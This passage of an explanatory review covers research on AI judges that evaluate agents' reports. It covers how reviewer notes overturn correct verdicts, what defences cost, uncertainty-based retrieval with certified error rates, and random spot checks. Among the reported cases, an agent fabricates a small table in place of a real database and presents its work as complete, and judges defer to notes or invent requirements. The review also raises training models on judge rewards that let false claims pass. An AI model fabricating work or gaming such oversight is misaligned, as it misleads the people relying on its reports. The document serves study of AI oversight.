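Negative notes generally overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than positive ones. On the database tasks, notes alleging failure overturned 61% of the correct passes, and notes alleging success overturned 34% of the correct fails. Negative notes also had the larger effect on three of the other four datasets. The exception was software repairs, where negative notes overturned 21% and positive notes 36%. For a judge of agents' reports, though, positive notes are usually the greater risk, because they lead it to accept false claims.

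### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues compared each overturned verdict with the same judge's run without a note, and sorted the failures into three kinds:

- **Over-trust.** The judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then adopts the note's verdict. In one case an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed all 200 rows, wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates the migration was completed successfully", and then failed the agent because an expert had said so.
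- **Hallucination.** The judge invents evidence or a requirement to justify the note. One task asked for three distinct, non-empty macros, which are stored sequences of editing commands. The judge confirmed that they met every stated condition, then marked the work down because two of them were not "meaningful".
- **Under-investigation.** The judge stops at the first sign that supports the note. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 and analysed that. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100. After a note saying that the work was complete, it never queried those tables and gave 95.

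Three AI models classified the failures by majority vote. They attributed 75% of Opus's failures and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust. Under-investigation accounted for 11% of failures for the two Claude judges together and 23% for all four judges. The open-weight judges' failures were split more evenly among the three kinds.

Three people independently labelled 97 of the failures, and their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The AI models labelled 26 of the same failures as hallucinations, compared with the people's 9, so the paper's shares for hallucination are probably too high. The people and the AI models agreed that over-trust was the most common failure.

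Over-trust can also be subtler than in the migration case. In another task, an agent listed a Chinese fiddle in the Metropolitan Museum as a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is one kind of huqin. Without a note, the judge treated this as a minor inaccuracy and passed the work with a confidence of 0.82. With a note, it found the same facts but called the identification incorrect and failed the work with a confidence of 0.92.

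### More investigation did not protect the Claude judges

If the notes worked by making judges investigate less, they should have overturned fewer verdicts when a judge investigated longer. This held for the open-weight judges, where the correlation between the number of turns a judge took and whether the note overturned its verdict was −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. The correlation was positive for the Claude judges, at 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet.

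These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not control how long a judge worked. Difficult cases may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt. A judge that finds evidence against the note may also spend extra turns trying to reconcile the two, like the judge in the migration case, which recounted the rows after finding that they contradicted the expert. The result does not show that longer investigation causes errors, but it also does not support the idea that telling a Claude judge to look harder would protect it.

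### What the defences cost

Brown and colleagues tried four defences on Sonnet. The first was one line in the instructions warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. The second required the judge to cite an observed fact for each requirement. The third was a page of advice on judging, distilled from the judge's past runs. The fourth was a second pass, without tools, that overturned a failing verdict if the judge had cited no specific failure.

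Each defence also reduced the corrections that a note sometimes prompts. The last three columns apply the measured rates to 2,000 verdicts, of which 1,500 (75%) are correct, close to Sonnet's accuracy without a note.

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Lost, of 1,500 | Gained, of 500 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 270 | 150 | −120 |
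| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Cited facts | 16% | 19% | 240 | 95 | −145 |
| Page of advice | 8% | 13% | 120 | 65 | −55 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 240 | 145 | −95 |

The starting rates differ from Sonnet's in the earlier table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues stress that the defences that prevented the most harm also removed the most corrections. But correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones three to one, so the one-line warning still leaves the judge far better off. Its writers knew what kind of note to expect, and a warning written without that knowledge would probably help less.

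Leaving the note out would give a net change of zero, better than any of the defences. That is the obvious choice when the note contains no evidence, but a real reviewer may know something useful. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) points out that studies of authority mostly measure how often a model follows a source, not whether the changes fix errors or create them. In the experiment with tool-using judges, about a third of the corrections came from a decisive new check that the judge had skipped without the note. In one, the judge found an archived copy of a web page it had been unable to open, and the page showed that the agent's claim was false.

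### What a trigger can reach

A trigger decides only whether the judge makes a check. It could help with under-investigation by making the judge run a query it would have skipped. It cannot help with over-trust, where the judge has already run the query and read the answer. By the human labels, a better trigger could prevent at most about 18% of the failures and could not prevent 73%. Another check might expose an invented fact, but it would not remove an invented requirement.

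A rule that triggers checks only when the judge is uncertain may miss failures that checking could fix. The judge that never looked at the real employee tables reported a confidence of 0.90 in its wrong score, so a rule that checks above 20% doubt would not have triggered a check. The judge that deferred to the expert about the 200 rows reported 0.70. The rule would have made that judge recount the rows, but it would have found 200 again. These two cases were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does not report how confidence relates to the kind of failure.

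Over-trust also lowers the value of a check. The rule p × L × d > c assumes that the judge acts on any error the check detects. Suppose the agent in the running example lost 22 rows, and the judge's instructions include a note that an expert has approved the migration. If the judge followed the note over the row count a third of the time, about the rate at which positive notes overturned correct fail verdicts on database tasks, the row count would save $6.70 of the $10 expected loss. It would still be worth a dollar, but repeating it would not recover the other $3.30. A coded comparison of the two tables would recover it if the result set the verdict and no model could overrule it.

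Errors that a judge confidently accepts, whether or not a note caused them, also matter when developers use its verdicts as a training reward. If the judge never checks claims it is sure of, the model being trained would be rewarded for those errors, though this is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

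## A judge that retrieves or abstains when unsure

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues apply the uncertainty rule to judging and use labelled cases to set the thresholds, so that the error rate stays below a level the operator chooses. A threshold alone does not limit how many wrong verdicts get through. For example, an operator who checks everything above 20% doubt cannot tell whether 2% or 30% of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

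### Two thresholds and a web search

The judge reads a question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is right. Each case goes through these steps:

1. The judge writes "True" or "False" from its own knowledge, then a short explanation.
2. The program reads the probabilities of the two words and computes their entropy.
3. If the entropy is no higher than a *knowledge threshold*, the program accepts the verdict and stops.
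4. Otherwise it sends the question, without the answer, to a web search engine and adds the top three results to the judge's prompt.
5. The judge gives a new verdict, and the program computes its entropy.
6. If that entropy is no higher than an *evidence threshold*, the program accepts the new verdict.
7. Otherwise the judge abstains and leaves the case to a person.

Accepting a verdict here means letting it stand, whether it is "True" or "False". In one example, the judge checks the answer "Steve Carell" to the question of who voices the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The judge called this a well-documented fact and wrote "True", but it wrote "False" when its prompt included search results naming Johnny Depp. With a knowledge threshold of 0.1, the program would run that search only if the judge had given "True" a probability below about 98%. If the judge had been more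 confident than that, its mistake would have been accepted at step 3.

To set the thresholds, the program runs both stages on every labelled case. From the results, it can calculate which verdicts any pair of thresholds would have accepted and how many of them would have been wrong. It chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping an upper estimate of the error rate within the operator's target.

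### Certifying an error rate

The program limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If the judge accepts 800 of 1,000 verdicts and 120 of those are wrong, the rate is 15% and coverage is 80%. Abstentions lower coverage but do not count as errors.

A low error rate on the labelled cases could be luck, so the program uses the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the highest true error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of so few errors. Suppose the operator wants to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and the judge has given 59 accepted verdicts without an error. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. That is below 5%, so the operator can certify the target with 95% confidence. With 58 verdicts the chance would be 5.1%, which is too high. With one error, the judge would need 93 accepted verdicts, and with two errors,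 124.

With an error target of 20%, the program can certify 1,000 accepted verdicts only if at most about 178 are wrong. This is why the measured error rates in the experiments are often near 18% at that target.

The bound does not require a good uncertainty score, so it can hold even where premise 1, that low confidence identifies the errors, is false. With an uninformative score, the program would accept everything if the judge were accurate enough overall and almost nothing otherwise. A better score increases coverage. When Badshah and colleagues trained a version of the judge to predict its own mistakes, coverage on HotpotQA at a 10% target rose from 4% to 44%.

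### What the experiments found

The four judges were open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. They judged answers by Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B to 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The researchers split each set in half at random 100 times, using one half to choose the thresholds and the other to test them. In all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, the average error rate was at or below the target, for targets from 5% to 25%.

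The table shows Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with a 20% target. The last column uses a stricter calculation, explained below.

| Question set | Verdicts right, no search | Verdicts right, always search | Coverage, no search | Coverage, both thresholds | Coverage, stricter calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
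| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The rise from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions is the most striking result, but the uncertainty rule accounts for only part of the method's gains. On TriviaQA and PopQA, a judge that searched every time would be wrong on 16% and 12% of verdicts, so it would meet the 20% target without any threshold or abstention. The thresholds matter more on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where that judge would be wrong on 21% and 24%. Badshah and colleagues compare their method with judges that never search, but not with one that always searches and abstains when still unsure, so the experiments do not show how much coverage comes from deciding when to search.

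The method also isn't designed to save searches, because the program doesn't factor in the number of searches when it picks the thresholds. On TriviaQA with a 20% target, the 14-billion-parameter judge could have accepted more than 80% of its verdicts from knowledge alone. With both thresholds, it accepted 45% from knowledge and searched for the rest. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted only 9% from knowledge. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, most accepted verdicts relied on a search for all four judges.

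In a control experiment, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the search-stage prompt but left the space for results empty. On HotpotQA, coverage at the 20% target rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% with real results, so about three-quarters of the gain came without any evidence. The paper's text gives coverage of 7% or less for all the controls without retrieval, which contradicts its own table. The difference between the prompts may explain the rise. The first prompt includes a solved example with the verdict "True", which could make the judge too ready to approve answers, and the search prompt has none.

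Search sometimes made the judge less certain. Entropy rose in 14% of cases on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on Natural Questions and 29% on HotpotQA, where the results were often only partly relevant or disagreed with one another. The evidence threshold can turn such cases into abstentions, but it can't catch a judge that misreads the evidence and becomes more certain of the wrong verdict.

The error rates also depend on how answers are graded. For the main results, a 7-billion-parameter model compared each answer with a reference answer. When the researchers required an exact match instead, the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on Natural Questions at the 20% target fell from 81% to 11%. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because exact matching marks many correct answers wrong, but a lenient or mistaken evaluator would make the guarantee look better than it is.

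Coverage fell when the answering model was stronger. On HotpotQA at the 20% target, the best judge covered 86% of cases for Qwen3-8B's answers and 53% for Llama 3.1 70B's. All these judges are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but coverage could fall in the same way wherever a cheap judge grades a more capable agent.

### When the web changes

Search results change, so thresholds set today may fail later. The researchers repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later and kept the old thresholds. To compare the old and new top-three results, they divided the number of pages in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, so many pages had changed. The average error rate still met every target, and coverage moved by at most about six points.

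This is good evidence for stable facts, because a new page about an old film usually gives the same cast. It is weaker evidence for claims about a company's systems, where the facts change. Badshah and colleagues also warn that any change to the task, the answering model or the judge requires new labelled cases. An operator who upgrades the agent that migrates databases would therefore need to label a new set.

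In the migration example, the first labelled set would also be hard to build. To certify a 5% error rate for row counts, someone would have to count the rows after at least 59 migrations. Once the judge was running, a web search could not reach the company's tables, so the judge would either accept a row count based on its own knowledge or, most likely, send it to a person.

### Choosing thresholds by trying many

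Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. In practice, the program tries many pairs and picks the passing pair that accepts the most verdicts. Each pair whose true error rate is slightly too high has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the program tried 100 unrelated pairs of that kind, as many as five might pass, and it would choose one of them.

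The stricter calculation corrects for this by dividing the 5% allowance by the number of pairs. With 1,000 labelled cases, there can be 1,000 candidate values for each threshold, or a million pairs. Certifying a 5% error rate would then take 328 accepted verdicts without an error instead of 59. At a 20% target, coverage on Natural Questions drops from 82% to 5%, as the last column of the table shows. At a 10% target, coverage on PopQA drops from 87% to zero.

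The correction is too harsh, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts and so don't give a million separate chances to pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues estimate that the best valid coverage is much closer to the uncorrected figures, and the average error rates support this estimate. But the error rates are averaged over 100 splits and have a spread of one to two points, so when the average is 18%, some single splits could exceed 20%.

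An operator can avoid most of the loss by trying fewer pairs. With 20 pairs fixed in advance, a 5% target would take 117 error-free verdicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses the same correction for a single threshold on a model's answers, dividing the allowance by the number of candidate thresholds. The operator can also choose the pair on one half of the labelled cases and certify it on the other half, which needs no correction because the second half played no part in the choice.

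### One error rate for two kinds of verdict

Even a valid guarantee applies only to the overall error rate among accepted verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 400 verdicts from its own knowledge, with 30% wrong, and 600 after a search, with 10% wrong. The true error rate is (120 + 60) / 1,000 = 18%, so the system meets a 20% target even though 30% of the verdicts it never checked are wrong.

Good results from verdicts made with search can offset bad results from verdicts made without it. The program accepts as many verdicts as possible, which favors raising the knowledge threshold as far as the combined limit allows. An operator can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each kind of verdict and allowing each a 2.5% chance of failure, which keeps the overall confidence at 95%. The 400 verdicts in the example would then fail their limit.

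The guarantee also counts every error equally. At a 5% target, 50 of 1,000 accepted verdicts may be wrong. If 40 of the 1,000 concern backups, where an error costs $5,000, and the other 960 concern dates, where an error costs $1, the system could get all 40 backup verdicts wrong and still meet its target. Those errors would cost $200,000, while 50 wrong dates would cost $50.

### Weighted losses and separate classes

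One fix is to limit the average loss instead of the number of errors. In this example, a limit of $10 per verdict would allow $10,000 of losses over 1,000 verdicts, which is the loss from two wrong backup verdicts. The Clopper–Pearson bound works only for outcomes that are either right or wrong, but Badshah and colleagues note that a related method, conformal risk control, works with other kinds of loss.

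The difficulty is the number of labelled cases needed. If one error can cost $5,000, an average loss below $10 means that such errors must affect fewer than 0.2% of accepted verdicts. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take 1,497 labelled verdicts, even if none of them contained such an error.

Setting a separate threshold for each class of stakes makes the problem more manageable, because errors on a rare class are no longer obscured by results on many trivial claims. But the operator has to deliberately collect labelled cases for the rare class. If 4% of claims are critical, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about 40 critical ones, and even if the judge gets all 40 right, that only certifies an error rate of at most 7.2%.

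For the most serious claims, certification may not be worth the trouble. By the earlier calculation, the judge should skip the $20 backup check only if the chance of error is below 0.4%. Showing that its unchecked verdicts are that reliable would require restoring 748 backups without a failure, at a cost of $14,960. An operator with a few backups a year should restore each one instead. Certification is more worthwhile for the many moderately serious claims, where there are plenty of cases to label and an occasional error does limited harm.

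### Random checks of confident verdicts

Labelled cases also go out of date, and an operator needs a way to notice when the judge gets worse. One way is to check a random sample of its confident verdicts, which the uncertainty rule never selects.

In the earlier example of a thousand verdicts, the judge left its 700 most confident verdicts unchecked, and 30 of them were wrong. If the operator checked 100 of these 700 at random with a reliable tool, it would find about four errors. The operator could then be 95% confident, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, that the error rate among the 700 was below about 9%. The checks would correct only about four errors, but they would provide an estimate that does not rely on the judge's confidence and 100 new labelled cases for setting the thresholds. If the budget is fixed, each random check also replaces a check on a doubtful verdict.

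A small random sample can miss the rare claims that matter most. If the operator checks 5% of all verdicts, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of the 40 backups. The operator can instead check half of the critical claims and 2% of the others. To estimate the total number of errors, it would then count each error it finds in a critical claim as two and each error it finds in the others as 50.

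Random checks could also help when a developer uses the verdicts as a training reward. Suppose the judge would always accept a false claim, and each accepted one earns the model being trained one point. If random checks catch 5% of these claims, the penalty for being caught must exceed 19 points for the model to lose points on average by making them. Infrequent checks therefore need a heavy penalty, and the penalty does not deter false claims that the checks cannot detect.

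### Searching every time, or asking a stronger judge

An operator could drop the trigger and have the judge always search, as in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025). In each of three rounds, the judge writes a query, summarises the top three results, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. It uses these notes to write the next query. After the third round, it reads its whole record and gives a verdict.

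The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, judging its own answers. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much the judge agrees with the majority of three human judges beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. AmbigQA consists of ambiguously worded questions.

| Judge | Model calls | Searches | Seconds per verdict | Kappa, AmbigQA | Kappa, HotpotQA |
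|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, results read directly | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SAGE, three rounds | 10 | 3 | 26.3 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search gave about half of the improvement on AmbigQA and more than half on HotpotQA. The second and third rounds of search also helped, but a fourth made the results worse because the judge had to read more repetitive and irrelevant text. Switching to a different search engine lowered SAGE's kappa on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70.

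The judge without search tended to approve wrong answers. Badshah and colleagues observe that it accepted claims that contradicted the same model's own answer to the question. A low uncertainty score in such a case reflects the judge's tendency to agree, which is a strong reason to search even when the score is low.

SAGE is also cheap, at about $0.0043 per verdict at April 2026 list prices. By the value-of-information rule, a check that settles a claim with a 1% chance of error is worth that price whenever the error would cost more than 43 cents. Time is a bigger constraint than money. Checking ten claims in turn, if they depended on one another, would take more than four minutes.

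More searching could not have fixed many of SAGE's remaining errors. In a sample of 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with the human majority, 32 involved accurate evidence that the judge misread or reasoned about badly. Badshah and colleagues leave it to future work to let the judge stop early when more evidence is unlikely to change the verdict.

For some claims, a better judge is more useful than a search. In Jung, Brahman and Choi's *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a cheap judge passes a case to a stronger model when it is unsure, and the method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human preferences. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed that level while judging almost 80% of the cases. This could suit a claim such as "the new layout is easier to maintain", which a search cannot settle. But the guarantee only covers agreement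 with people, who may disagree with one another or be wrong.

### Two signals instead of one

In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tried to catch confident errors with a second signal. Their fact-checker measures *certainty* as the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False", so a judge that gives them 90% and 10% has a certainty of 0.8. If the two most likely tokens mean the same verdict, the certainty is 1.

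To measure *consistency*, the model explains the claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false. A separate model estimates how strongly each pair of explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that knows the capital is Canberra will say so under either assumption, so its explanations agree. A model that doesn't know will fit its explanations to each assumption, so they will contradict each other.

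| Certainty | Consistency | What the fact-checker does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives its verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Runs repeated searches and reviews the evidence after each one |

An ordinary uncertainty rule would skip the claims in the second row. For those claims, a search aimed at the conflict did better than general repeated searching on all three test sets, with F1 scores of 0.66 against 0.58, 0.67 against 0.55, and 0.57 against 0.55. F1 here combines how many claims of each kind the system identifies with how often those identifications are right. Wang and colleagues did not compare these results with leaving the same claims unchecked, so the scores don't show how many errors the extra searches corrected.

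GPT-4o scored 0.76 on false claims in HoVER, a dataset whose claims require combining several facts, compared with 0.66 when it used FIRE, an earlier system that searches when the model states low confidence. The sample had only 190 claims. Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds from the distribution of the scores, so the system has no guaranteed error rate.

The evidence for combining the signals is also mixed. Consistency alone had a lower calibration error than the combined score in 9 of 15 comparisons, although the paper describes the combination as best in nearly all of them. The explanations under opposite assumptions may account for most of the benefit.

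For claim A, that the agent copied all 4,812 rows, this method would probably do better than entropy. A judge that has never seen the tables could write one plausible story in which every row arrived and another in which some went missing. The contradiction would lower the consistency and trigger a check, even if the judge had only 2% doubt. The same would happen with almost any private fact, so the signal would work much like a rule to check every claim about the state of a system.

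### Buying another judgment

The remaining approach compares possible checks by what they might change. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use one model to choose among several candidate solutions to a problem and to repair the best ones. It first judges every candidate against a list of requirements. The program then spends the rest of its budget on extra judgments, starting with the highest value of

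A = I × H × D / κ

I is 1 if the requirement could still change the decision about that candidate, and 0 if not. H is the entropy of the current judgment, D is higher for candidates close to the boundary between being chosen and rejected, and κ is the expected cost of another judgment.

The formula resembles the value of information but leaves out the loss from an error. The table applies the formula to the three migration claims that have a check, with I and D set to 1, and then multiplies the result by that loss.

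| Claim | Entropy | Cost of a check | Score | Score × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Row count | 0.098 | $1 | 0.098 | 49 |
| B. Creation date | 0.673 | $1 | 0.673 | 0.67 |
| D. Backup | 0.199 | $20 | 0.010 | 50 |

If the judge ignored the loss, it would check the creation date first and the backup last. Including the loss puts the backup first, followed closely by the row count. Ranking the checks by expected saving per dollar gives the same order.

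Tomihari and Ichikawa's system uses its budget for more judgments by the same model, not for new evidence, so a confident error can remain however many judgments the model makes. They tested the whole system with two models on eight sets of coding and reasoning problems. In nine of the 16 combinations, it was more accurate than a method that only chose among the original candidates. It was equally accurate in four and less accurate in three. The experiments do not separate the effect of the formula from that of the repairs, and Tomihari and Ichikawa describe the score behind the judgments as a heuristic without a probabilistic guarantee.

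Another part of the system may be more useful for judging agents' reports. The model can mark each requirement "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". Its instructions state that an agent's claims are not proof, and the program changes any verdict without valid cited evidence to "unknown". A judge that followed these instructions would mark the row count "unknown", however plausible the agent's sentence looked, because that sentence is its only support. A program could then run the query for every claim marked "unknown".
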